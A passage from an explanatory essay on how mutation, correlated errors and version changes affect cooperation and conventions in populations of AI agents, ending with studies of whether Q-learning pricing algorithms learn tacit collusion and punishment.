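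Mutation doesn't help in every setting. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, study players who choose to cooperate or defect without responding to what others did before. In this setting, random changes pull the cooperation rate towards one half. If 10% would otherwise cooperate, a 5% chance of switching at random to each action raises the figure to 14%, but if 90% would cooperate, it lowers the figure to 86%. Where agents can only react to a costless signal sent before a single game, the effect of exploration also depends on the network. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, found that cooperation peaked at an exploration rate near 0.001 when agents met only their neighbours, but that exploration barely helped when anyone could meet anyone.

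How mutants are generated matters even in Nowak's model. When he drew the mutants' probabilities evenly from the whole range, instead of favouring the extremes, many games no longer reached the maximum payoff. Another study he cites found, as García and Traulsen's did, that cooperation suffers when mutants resemble the residents.

### Released models are not random draws

New AI models arrive often enough to make the rare-mutant assumption doubtful. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a 2026 count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines models' benchmark results into a single capability index. The lead on this index had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. These figures measure the pace of releases, not how fast agents are replaced, because operators don't all switch whenever the lead changes. Old and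 new models also overlap. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

The comparison also depends on how new models arise, not just how often. In Nowak's simulations, every mutant is a separate random draw from a huge range of strategies, whereas developers design their models, release only a few kinds and run many copies of each.

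Suppose that 1,000 agents revise their strategies once a day and that operators replace each agent every seven weeks. If the replacements are spread evenly and each brings a different random strategy, about 20 agents change each day. That is a mutation rate of 2%, well inside the range where Nowak finds nearly full cooperation. If all the operators instead adopt the same release on the same day, the average rate is still 2%, but the population receives only one new strategy every seven weeks. It no longer has the steady supply of varied strategies that protected cooperation in the simulations.

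Drift matters less in this case too. If unconditional cooperators started as half the population, chance would typically change their share by only about 11 percentage points in 49 daily revisions. How the next release responds to a defection would matter more than anything that happened between releases.

Some variety comes from how operators use a model. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. They multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, and varied the language of the instructions. Both changes affected cooperation rates, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff shown was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when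 told they were cooperative.

A population of copies with different instructions may therefore contain several strategies. Tkadlec and colleagues found that variation in behaviour can promote cooperation even when agents that copy a strategy don't inherit the variation, so differences between prompts could in principle supply some of the variation that mutation would. A thousand agents with the same model and the same instructions provide little variety.

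### How often do language-model agents make mistakes?

Han and colleagues compared each agent's ten moves with four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. Agents departed from the closest matching strategy in about 7% to 21% of rounds.

These departures aren't necessarily mistakes. An agent may be following some other rule, and because the instructions announced ten rounds, it may defect near the end deliberately. But choosing the closest rule after the fact can hide real mistakes. Three of the five models were their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and stronger models may be more consistent. Even so, an error rate of 0.01%, like Nowak's usual noise floor, would be surprisingly low for agents like these. His model began to lose efficiency in some games when the noise floor reached about 1%.

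The table shows how the error rate affects each agent's expected total when two agents follow the same strategy and each makes the opposite of its intended move with a fixed probability. It uses b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and generous tit for tat again forgives two defections in three.

| Error rate | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 7% | 13.8 | 18.1 |
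| 21% | 11.2 | 14.9 |

At an error rate of 0.01%, forgiveness adds almost nothing, but at 7% it adds more than four points a game. A convention among strangers that depends on agents' records would be harder to sustain. If each of two partners errs 7% of the time, at least one errs in about 13.5% of their meetings. In the community that Fudenberg and Wolitzky modelled, no cooperation survives in this game once failures reach one in nine, or about 11%.

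Agents' behavior also depends on how much of the past they can see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while varying the number of past rounds shown to seven language models. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 99% of moves when shown one past round, 85% with three, 36% with five and 23% with ten. The other six stayed above 93% over the same range. With no history, every model cooperated less than it did with one round, and one cooperated in only 3% of moves.

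Forgetting therefore differs from the small random errors of a trembling hand. An operator who changes the length of the history may change the strategy of every copy at once, without changing the model. Misjudging a partner can also last for many rounds. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced an opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models noticed the change but took about 24.5 rounds longer than people to adapt. If games last ten rounds on average, most would end before the model adapted.

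### Do copies make the same mistakes?

The rare-error assumption requires mistakes to be independent as well as rare, and tests of language models suggest that their mistakes are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are especially likely to agree when wrong if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture, or are more accurate. Using models from several developers doesn't fully solve the problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models from different developers when they judged how prediction markets should be settled.

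*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents from one model family tended to succeed or fail together, and that passing answers along a chain or debating them often strengthened this tendency. The strength of the effect varied greatly with the kind of question.

Those results come from questions with known answers. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) studied something closer to a convention, in which agents infer what their teammates want or which signalling rules they use. When there was evidence to use, GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of teammates and Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11%. If three copies of the same model made independent errors, all three would misread the same teammate about 3.4% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% with Claude Opus 5.5. In fact, they did so 16% and 9% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes,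 but its copies shared most of them.

Adding copies of an agent cannot remove an error they share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that even counting model families may overstate a system's diversity. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula in which m agents whose errors have correlation ρ provide as much evidence as m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent agents. If ρ is 0.6, ten agents provide as much evidence as about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that figure above 1.7.

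### Which results need independent errors?

Beaumaster and Schrater prove that the effect of shared errors on cooperation, which isn't always harmful, depends on how the harm from separate errors combines. Suppose two agents each err 20% of the time. If either error is enough to ruin a joint task, independent errors ruin it 36% of the time and completely shared errors only 20%. If the task fails only when both agents err, independent errors ruin it 4% of the time and completely shared errors 20%.

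Under grim trigger, an error by either player permanently ends cooperation. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, cooperation between two players lasts about 50 rounds on average when their errors are independent and 100 when they always err together. The difference is much larger in a community of 100 where any defection spreads. At least one player errs in 63% of rounds if errors are independent, but in only 1% if everyone errs at once.

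Enforcement by several witnesses resembles the task that fails only when everyone errs. A group may rely on three residents to notice an offence because they are unlikely to all miss it. If the three are copies of one model, though, they may miss the same offences and be little better than a single witness.

The payoffs in the table for tit for tat and generous tit for tat don't depend on whether the two players' errors coincide. Each player's chance of cooperating depends only on its partner's last move, so the average is the same either way. Tit for tat still cooperates half the time in a very long game, although two players who always err together switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and never take turns defecting.

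Boyd's proof that mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable is more vulnerable, because it needs mistakes to produce every possible sequence of moves. If two win-stay lose-shift players always err together, they both defect, earn 0, and then return to cooperation, so neither ever sees its partner defect alone. A mutant that differs only by continuing to cooperate after its partner defects alone therefore earns the same payoff and can spread by drift. A defector that doesn't share the mutant's errors can then exploit it in every round and earn 30 points, instead of the 15.8 it would earn against win-stay lose-shift.

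If the correlation between players' errors is below 1, one player still sometimes errs alone, so some of the protection remains. At a correlation of 0.6, lone errors are 40% as common as they would be if errors were independent. Under Sugden's rule with a 1% error rate, this would shrink an unconditional cooperator's disadvantage from about 0.09 points a game to roughly 0.04, making it harder for selection to outweigh chance.

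Errors can also repeat from one round to the next. If a tit-for-tat player overlooks each defection with an independent probability of 10%, an opponent that always defects earns 5.7 points on average, compared with 20 for cooperating. But if a model always misreads a particular kind of message as cooperation, a newcomer that discovers this can send the message in every round and earn 30 points, both from that model and from every other copy of it.

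## How many identical newcomers does it take to overturn a convention?

If every copy of a model can misread the same message, the copies can also all abandon a convention at the same time. Theories of how one convention replaces another mostly assume that agents deviate independently. Under that assumption, a convention falls only when enough agents happen to make mistakes at the same time.

### Counting simultaneous errors

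Evolutionary stability tests a convention against a small group of mutants that enters once. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, instead studied errors that can occur in every period. The clearest case is a coordination game, where each agent does best by doing what the others do. Agents normally switch to whichever action is doing better, but occasionally one makes an error. Without errors, the population would settle on one convention permanently, but errors eventually dislodge every convention, so the important question is which one the population follows most of the time.

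When there are two conventions, the one that takes more simultaneous errors to leave is stochastically stable, which means the population spends almost all its time there as the error rate approaches zero. The economist Peyton Young published a similar theory in the same year, in which agents respond to a sample of others' recent actions.

This example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that 100 agents all interact with one another. Two agents earn 3 each if both follow the high convention, 2 each if both follow the low one, and nothing if they follow different ones. If a share x follows the low convention, an agent averages 3(1 − x) under the high convention and 2x under the low one. Agents therefore earn more under the low convention once x passes 60%, so it takes 61 errors to overturn the high convention but only 41 to overturn the low one.

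If each agent errs independently in 1% of periods, the chance that at least 61 err in the same period is about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁵, and the chance that at least 41 do is about 1 × 10⁻⁵⁴. The second chance is about 10⁴⁰ times the first, so in the long run the population almost always follows the high convention.

A version change needs no such coincidence. If a developer replaces 61 of the agents on one day with a version that follows the low convention, the other 39 do better by switching too, and everyone then earns 2 instead of 3. The developer can withdraw the old model on an announced date without persuading the agents' operators that the new version is better, and every agent that still depends on the old model has to move to another by then. The effect on the convention depends on what share of the agents move and whether they all move to the same replacement.

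The theory's long-run predictions can also take far too long to matter. With independent errors, the low convention in this example would last about 10⁵⁴ periods before the population switched to the high one. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, call such waiting times a pervasive criticism of stochastic stability, since a prediction that takes a billion periods to come true may be no use on a human timescale. Longer-lasting errors help, but not nearly enough. If an agent that has strayed from the high convention has only a 10% chance of returning in each period, about 9% of agents are astray at any time, and the chance of 61 being astray at once is still only about 7 × 10⁻³⁸.

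### Error rates that depend on the convention

Counting errors works only if errors are about equally likely under every convention. Bergin and Lipman (1996) showed how important this assumption is in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. In their example, two agents earn 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the agent that chose action 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Both agents earn more under the convention of choosing action 1, but action 2 is safer because it guarantees at least 4.

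If a share y of the population chooses action 2, action 1 earns 8(1 − y) and action 2 earns 4(1 − y) + 6y. These are equal at y = 40%. It therefore takes errors by about 40% of agents to overturn the action 1 convention, in which agents earn 8, and about 60% to overturn the action 2 convention, in which they earn 6. With a uniform error rate, the population spends nearly all its time earning 6.

Bergin and Lipman point out that agents already earning 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment, while agents earning 6 might experiment in the hope of earning more. Suppose the error rate is ε when most agents choose action 2, the safer convention, and εᵃ when most choose action 1, the better one. With N agents, the chance of leaving the better convention is then roughly proportional to ε raised to the power 0.4aN, and the chance of leaving the safer one to ε raised to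 the power 0.6N. If a is above 1.5, the better convention becomes harder to leave than the safer one, and the prediction reverses. For example, if agents experiment 1% of the time when they earn 6, the prediction reverses if they experiment less than about 0.1% of the time when they earn 8.

Their general theorem covers any long-run outcome that is possible without errors. Under almost any account of how errors affect behaviour, some pattern of small error rates will keep the population arbitrarily close to that outcome. Which convention is selected therefore depends on assumptions about how error rates differ between conventions, not on errors alone.

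In the theorem, one error rate can become vanishingly small relative to another. If one is always a fixed multiple of the other, say ten times as high, the standard prediction still holds as both rates approach zero. But real error rates don't approach zero, and a fixed multiple can then be enough to change the outcome. In the population of 100, suppose agents get the complicated high convention wrong 1% of the time and the simpler low convention wrong less than 0.1% of the time. They will spend most of their time in the low convention, even though leaving it takes 20 fewer errors than leaving the high one.

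*Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) describes a reply by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull, who assumed that avoiding mistakes takes effort and that players try harder when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. Under certain conditions, error rates then stay within the same order of magnitude, and the original predictions hold again. This account is reasonable for people who decide how careful to be, but less convincing for a language model whose errors depend on how familiar a convention is from its training.

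Error rates can also vary over time for all agents at once. Tieman and Houba (1998), in *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games*, give an example with ten agents and two conventions with payoffs of 2 and 1. In each period, the error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.5%. The population spends about four times as long in the worse convention as it would at a constant 1.25%, the same average rate. The chance that many errors coincide rises much faster than the error rate, so nearly all switches happen in the 2% periods. Leaving the better convention takes seven simultaneous errors, while leaving the worse one takes four. Compared with the constant rate, the varying rate therefore makes leaving the better convention about 13 times as likely and leaving the worse one about three times as likely.

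With 100 agents, occasional bad periods can make a convention much more likely to fall. If the error rate is 0.5% in 99 periods out of 100 and 50% in the remaining one, the average is still about 1%. But the high convention now has about one chance in 5,700 of falling in any period, because 61 errors are not very unusual when half the agents are expected to make errors. A faulty update to a tool that all the agents use could cause such a period.

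### Errors and decisions made in blocks

Copies of a model share many of their mistakes even in ordinary periods. The table shows the effect on the 100-agent example, assuming that each model errs in 1% of periods, all its copies err together, and different models err independently.

| Make-up of the population | Chance per period that the high convention falls | Chance per period that the low convention falls | Share of time in the low convention |
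|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 6 × 10⁻⁹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | Almost none |
| Ten models, 10 copies each | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% |
| Five models, 20 copies each | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% |
| Two models, 50 copies each | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |
| One model, 100 copies | 1% | 1% | 50% |

The high convention is very durable even with only a few independent models. With a single model, it lasts 100 periods on average, and its higher payoff gives it no advantage because any error moves every agent to the other convention at once. Real copies of a model make some of their errors separately, so the convention's durability in a population that runs on one model should fall between these two cases.

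Agents may also change together on purpose. Newton argues that models with independent errors give such changes too little weight. If two players would each lose by changing alone but both gain by changing together, the standard model treats their joint change as two separate accidents, with a probability of about ε². A harmful mistake by one player has a probability of about ε, so as errors become rarer, the joint change becomes far less likely than the mistake. Newton's alternative, coalitional stochastic stability, makes joint changes that benefit everyone involved more likely than harmful individual errors.

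Letting agents change together when the group gains can alter which convention lasts. In one of Newton's examples, a man bargains with several women over who will have control in a marriage. With independent errors, adding more women tends to produce arrangements that are worse for him, even though competition between them ought to strengthen his position. If beneficial joint changes are sufficiently more likely than errors, the arrangement he prefers prevails. Newton also expects joint changes to shorten the wait for a new convention considerably, because a group that gains by changing together has a reason to continue, whereas an agent left worse off by a mistake does not.

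In the population of 100, no group would gain by leaving the high convention. A group that leaves the low convention gains immediately if it has at least 68 members, because its members then average slightly more than 2. A group of 41 would also overturn the low convention, but its members would average only 1.2 until the others followed. Deliberate joint changes therefore favour the high convention, provided that large groups can form or smaller ones will accept a temporary loss. Version changes have no such bias, because an operator may adopt a new version that is cheaper or writes better code without checking which convention it follows.

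Smaller groups that coordinate can also delay a change that would benefit everyone. Newton and Angus studied agents on a network that can follow an old convention, which pays 1 for each neighbour that matches, or a better one, which pays α. Suppose two neighbours have both switched to the better convention, and each has one other neighbour that will keep the old one. Each earns α from its partner and would earn only 1 by returning alone, so neither switches back, and other agents may eventually join them. If the two can decide together, they can both return to the old convention and earn 2 each. They will do this if α is below 2, and the better convention will then not spread from this pair.

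Newton and Angus found that coalitions always speed up the change to a better convention if that convention is good enough or if large enough coalitions can form. Small coalitions also cannot slow the change when everyone interacts with everyone, but they report in their published summary that local coalitions can greatly delay it in more complex networks. If operators each control a few agents and update them as a group, the outcome may therefore depend on which agents each operator controls.

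### Critical mass in theory and with people

Experiments on this question usually add a committed minority, a group whose members always use the alternative convention. The critical mass is the smallest such group that gets everyone else to switch. It can be much less than half the population, even when the two conventions are equally good, because residents respond to the few partners they have met recently rather than to the whole population.

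Suppose each resident in a large population follows whichever of two conventions was more common among its last five partners. If 20% of agents are committed to the alternative, about 6% of residents will switch because, by chance, they met it at least three times in five. The alternative then makes up about 25% of all choices, so more residents meet it three times, and the process continues until everyone has switched. If only 15% are committed, the process stalls when the alternative makes up about a fifth of all choices. The critical mass, the smallest committed share that can overturn the convention, is about 17% in this model. It is about 11% with a memory of three partners and 22% with a memory of nine, and it approaches 50% as memory grows longer.

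Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, report that the critical mass in theoretical models falls between 10% and 40%. Controlled experiments with people support a threshold of 25%, the figure Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. Observations outside the laboratory vary more. Some studies propose 30% to 40% for changes in gender conventions among corporate leaders, while others find that 0.3% of a population can set off substantial changes in language.

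### Critical mass among language-model agents

Ashery and colleagues tested populations of language-model agents, usually 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a population.

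Populations of all four models settled on a single letter out of ten, although nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement across the whole group. Three of the models did so within 15 population rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even when agents with no history chose them equally often. In one test, agents running Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose between Q and M. They picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which was not significantly different from half, and 56% of the time by their third. The difference came from how they responded to mixed experiences. After two failed interactions in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time. After two failures in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention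 and Q the weak one. A developer who tested only single agents with no history would have missed this bias.

To measure the critical mass, the researchers filled every agent's memory with one of the two letters and added committed agents that always played the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat, depending on the model and on which convention the residents held. Strong conventions took larger committed groups to overturn than weak ones. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents.

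A minority of about 11% to 17% could overturn a convention among agents that simply followed the majority in their memory, since Ashery and colleagues used a memory length of three for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and five for the other models. The models' biases must therefore account for much of the spread. The LLM agents were also more likely to deviate from a weak convention than from a strong one, so their error rates depended on the convention, as Bergin and Lipman argued they might.

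The thresholds depend partly on how the researchers defined success. For three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the minority had to convert the population within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Developers have since replaced all four models with much more capable ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The differences between models are more informative. If two models can differ this much in the same simple game, an operator cannot take the 25% found with people as a safe limit for its own system.

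The experiments also kept the residents' model fixed. Updating that model might change how large a minority the residents could withstand, even if the new version followed the same convention.

### Memory and the shape of the network

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks where each agent interacted with only three neighbours. They set the agents' memory to two, five or ten interactions and ran 432 simulations in which the agents chose from ten letters.

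Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised, had more clustering or a more centralised structure. The table shows how often neighbours matched at the end and how many single interactions a population took to settle into a stable pattern.

| | Matches, memory of 2 | Matches, memory of 10 | Time to settle, memory of 2 | Time to settle, memory of 10 |
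|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised networks** | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| **Centralised networks** | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

A network could settle while its agents still used different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use on both centralised and decentralised networks, and the centralised ones always kept more. With a memory of ten, centralised networks settled about three times as fast, but largely because separate clusters had each settled on their own letter. Agents that connected different clusters matched their partners least often, and longer memory made this worse.

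Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied how conventions form and did not test whether newcomers can overturn them. They found that a rule called fictitious play described the agents' choices well. Under this rule, an agent assumes that its partner will choose as recent partners did and picks the best reply. In a game with two equally good letters, this means choosing the letter that appears most often in its memory. They also showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and each made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time.

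If agents behave this way, the effect of newcomers should depend on where they enter as well as how many there are. An agent with three neighbours will usually adopt a convention that two of them share. Identical newcomers that replace most of one cluster could therefore convert the rest of it but have little effect elsewhere, while the same number spread thinly across the network might convert nobody. The experiments so far have not tested this.

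### Merging two groups

A merger brings in many newcomers that already share a convention and expect others to follow it. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 2, everyone ends up following the high convention if the group that starts with it makes up at least 41 of the 100 agents in the merged population. Until then, both groups do worse than before the merger. If they are equal in size, payoffs fall from 3 to about 1.5 in the group with the high convention and from 2 to about 1 in the other.

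In 2003 the economists Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer published a laboratory experiment on merging groups with different conventions. Pairs of participants, acting as small firms, worked together to identify pictures of offices and developed their own shorthand for describing them. When the experimenters merged the firms, performance dropped because the newcomers had learned a different shorthand. Participants had expected the merged firms to do better, so they underestimated how much the difference in conventions would hurt, even though everyone wanted to be understood.

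### When the newcomers gain by defecting

All these experiments used coordination games, in which no agent gains by defecting. A committed agent that plays the wrong letter loses 50 points, and so does its partner. In the donation game, a newcomer that defects gains at its partner's expense, and residents that stop cooperating may be protecting themselves rather than adopting the newcomer's convention. The measured thresholds of 2% to 67% therefore don't apply to cooperation that depends on retaliation.

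The theory carries over in one special case. If agents can only play tit for tat or always defect for a whole repeated game, each strategy does better than the other when enough agents use it, so choosing between them is a coordination game. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it takes about 95 agents out of 100 to overturn tit for tat but only about seven to overturn defection, so cooperation is stochastically stable by a wide margin. If each agent independently changes strategy in 1% of periods, seven change in the same period about once every 14,000 periods.

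Unconditional cooperators undo this result. Suppose that half the residents have stopped retaliating, either through drift or because a new version replaced them, and that a share y of the population now defects. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat resident loses 1 and an unconditional cooperator loses 10, an average loss of 5.5. The average resident therefore earns

20(1 − y) − 5.5y = 20 − 25.5y.

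A defector averages 16.5 against these residents and gets nothing from other defectors, for a total of 16.5(1 − y). The two are equal when

20 − 25.5y = 16.5 − 16.5y,

which gives 3.5 = 9y, or y ≈ 39%. Defectors above that share earn more than the average resident, compared with an invasion barrier of 94% if every resident retaliated. More generally, if a share x of the residents never retaliates, the threshold is (17 − 27x)/(18(1 − x)).

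A second threshold comes from comparing individual strategies instead of using the average resident. If agents copy the strategies that score well, cooperation still recovers as long as tit for tat makes up more than 1/18 of the whole population. The table compares the two thresholds.

| Residents that never retaliate | Defectors out-earn the average resident above | Defectors win by individual imitation above |
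|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| 25% | 76% | 93% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |
| 60% | 11% | 86% |

The lower threshold applies when operators replace agents in blocks. Suppose the residents are all copies of one model, and differences in their instructions make half of them retaliate. An operator then replaces 40% of the population with a new version that always defects. The new version averages 9.9 points and the old one 9.8, so an operator that compares only these scores will conclude that the new version is slightly better. If it then replaces the remaining copies, every agent will earn 0. Comparing the new version's score with the 20 points that each agent earned before the release would have revealed the loss.

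## Do learning algorithms acquire punishments that work on a new partner?

The calculations so far have assumed that some share of the residents retaliates. Agents that learn by trial and error must first learn to retaliate, from experience with particular partners. Pricing algorithms are the best-studied case. Two sellers whose algorithms learn to keep prices high follow a cooperative convention at their customers' expense, which economists call tacit collusion if the sellers never agreed on it. Researchers broadly agree that simple algorithms can learn to charge high prices in simulations, but disagree about whether the algorithms also learn to punish a seller that undercuts.

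### How a pricing algorithm learns

The main studies use Q-learning. For each situation s and each price a, the algorithm stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges a now and chooses the best prices afterwards. After each period it updates only the estimate it has just tested:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

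The learning rate α sets how much weight a new experience gets, and the discount factor δ plays the same role as the continuation probability. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an estimate of 6 rises to about 6.08 if the seller earns 0.34 and its highest estimate in the next situation is 6.5. The algorithm normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by charging a random one. At first it chooses every price at random, and it then explores less and less until it almost never does.

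Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) placed two such algorithms in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. Each algorithm saw both sellers' last prices, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. Each product cost 1 to make. Two sellers each maximising their own profit for a single period would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93.

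These prices create a prisoner's dilemma. Under the paper's demand formula, each seller earns about 0.34 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 if both charge the competitive one. A seller that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price can earn 0.41, leaving the rival with 0.20. Grim trigger would sustain the monopoly price for any δ above about 0.4, and the sellers' δ was 0.95.

In the case they examined most closely, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of algorithms until neither algorithm's choices had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the pairs earned 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. Lowering δ to 0.35 cut the gain to 16%. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no memory of past prices.

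To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both sellers follow the rules they had learned. The rival cut its own price in response, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. A rival that had been charging 1.78 dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the first cut. The forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period. They argue that a punishment would produce this overshoot, but a mechanical return to the old prices probably would not.

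The algorithms never learned grim trigger. The researchers attribute this to random exploration, which would soon have set off the punishment and trapped both sellers at low prices, so only pairs that could restart cooperation sustained it.

### The rematching test

If an algorithm has learned a general way to punish rivals, the punishment should also work on a rival it has never met. Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different sessions, switched exploration off and let them keep learning. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". The profit gain then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. Recovery still took tens of thousands of periods. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, 30,000 periods would last more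 than three months.

Because the algorithms were still learning, the results of this test reflect both what they had learned before and what they learned from the new rival. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) switched learning off in a similar market with 20 prices and eight levels of production cost. Pairs that had trained together earned between 70% and 87% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition. When the researchers paired algorithms from training runs that differed only in their random starting point, average profits fell to the competitive level. Letting the new pairs play until they settled made no difference.

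Two pairs of algorithms could settle on the same high price and still respond differently to a price cut. Eschenbaum and colleagues took one algorithm from each of two such pairs and matched them with each other. The new pair could settle into several outcomes, but none was the high price both algorithms had charged in training, so having learned the same price wasn't enough for them to cooperate.

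In the largest test so far, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' market and then switched learning off. They measured prices on a scale from 0, the competitive price, to 1, the monopoly price. Pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78. In 2,000 random pairings of strangers, the average was 0.13, or about 1.53. Even strangers whose original pairs had charged the same price averaged only 0.14.

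| | Calvano and colleagues (profits) | Eschenbaum and colleagues (profits) | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained together** | 85% | 70% to 87% | 67% |
| **Strangers, learning off** | – | About 0% | 13% |
| **Strangers, learning on, at first** | About 20% | Above 0% | – |
| **Strangers, after relearning** | Somewhat below 85% | Relatively high | – |

All figures give the position between the competitive outcome (0%) and the monopoly outcome (100%).

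### High prices that carry over without punishment

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices could survive a new partner when each algorithm was given only its own last price and not its rival's. In the markets where these algorithms learned to charge high prices, mainly those with higher costs, newly matched pairs did almost exactly as well as the original pairs, probably because an algorithm with so little information cannot fit its behaviour closely to one rival.

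An algorithm that can't observe its rival's price can't punish a price cut. With learning switched off, its prices follow the same course whatever the rival does, so it resembles an unconditional cooperator more than a player of tit for tat. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a newcomer can undercut a rival that always charges the monopoly price and earn 0.41 instead of 0.34 in every period. High prices therefore survive with a new partner only if that partner has no more profitable reply or hasn't found one.

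Sellers may not want to keep ignoring their competitors' prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales data, either with or without their competitors' prices. If all sellers leave those prices out and experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere, including near the collusive level. In a mixed market, however, sellers that include competitors' prices earn strictly more than those that don't. In the only equilibrium, all sellers include them and prices become competitive. These sellers don't use Q-learning, so the result doesn't contradict Eschenbaum and colleagues' simulations, but it suggests that a seller would gain by breaking such an arrangement.

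### Is the price war a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the forced price cut and got the published result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices, after about five periods on average. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 on average, much as it did after a forced cut, and prices then recovered similarly.

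They also traced where each pair would go from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, all 225 led to the same resting point, either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. Such a pair will return there after any disturbance, so a return after a price cut doesn't show that the algorithms were responding to the cut in particular. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92% of their sessions and read it as a sign that cooperation restarts after any deviation. But the return isn't automatic, since in pairs whose estimates were random numbers, only 70% of trials returned to the starting prices, and those trials took about 14 periods instead of five.

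Neither finding rules out punishment. Grim trigger also responds to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. Two players using win-stay lose-shift return to mutual cooperation from every possible situation, yet that strategy deters defection in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The findings show only that the drop and recovery are poor evidence of punishment by themselves. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Arnoud den Boer and colleagues had already shown that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern.

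The tests against scripted rivals fit less well with the idea that the algorithms learned a convention of reward and punishment. One rival played grim trigger and began by cooperating, so an algorithm could have kept prices high by not undercutting it. Instead, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods and set off permanent competitive pricing. Against nine scripted rivals, the algorithms averaged 0.16 on the price scale, and they averaged no more than 0.22 against any one of them, even a rival that always charged the monopoly price.

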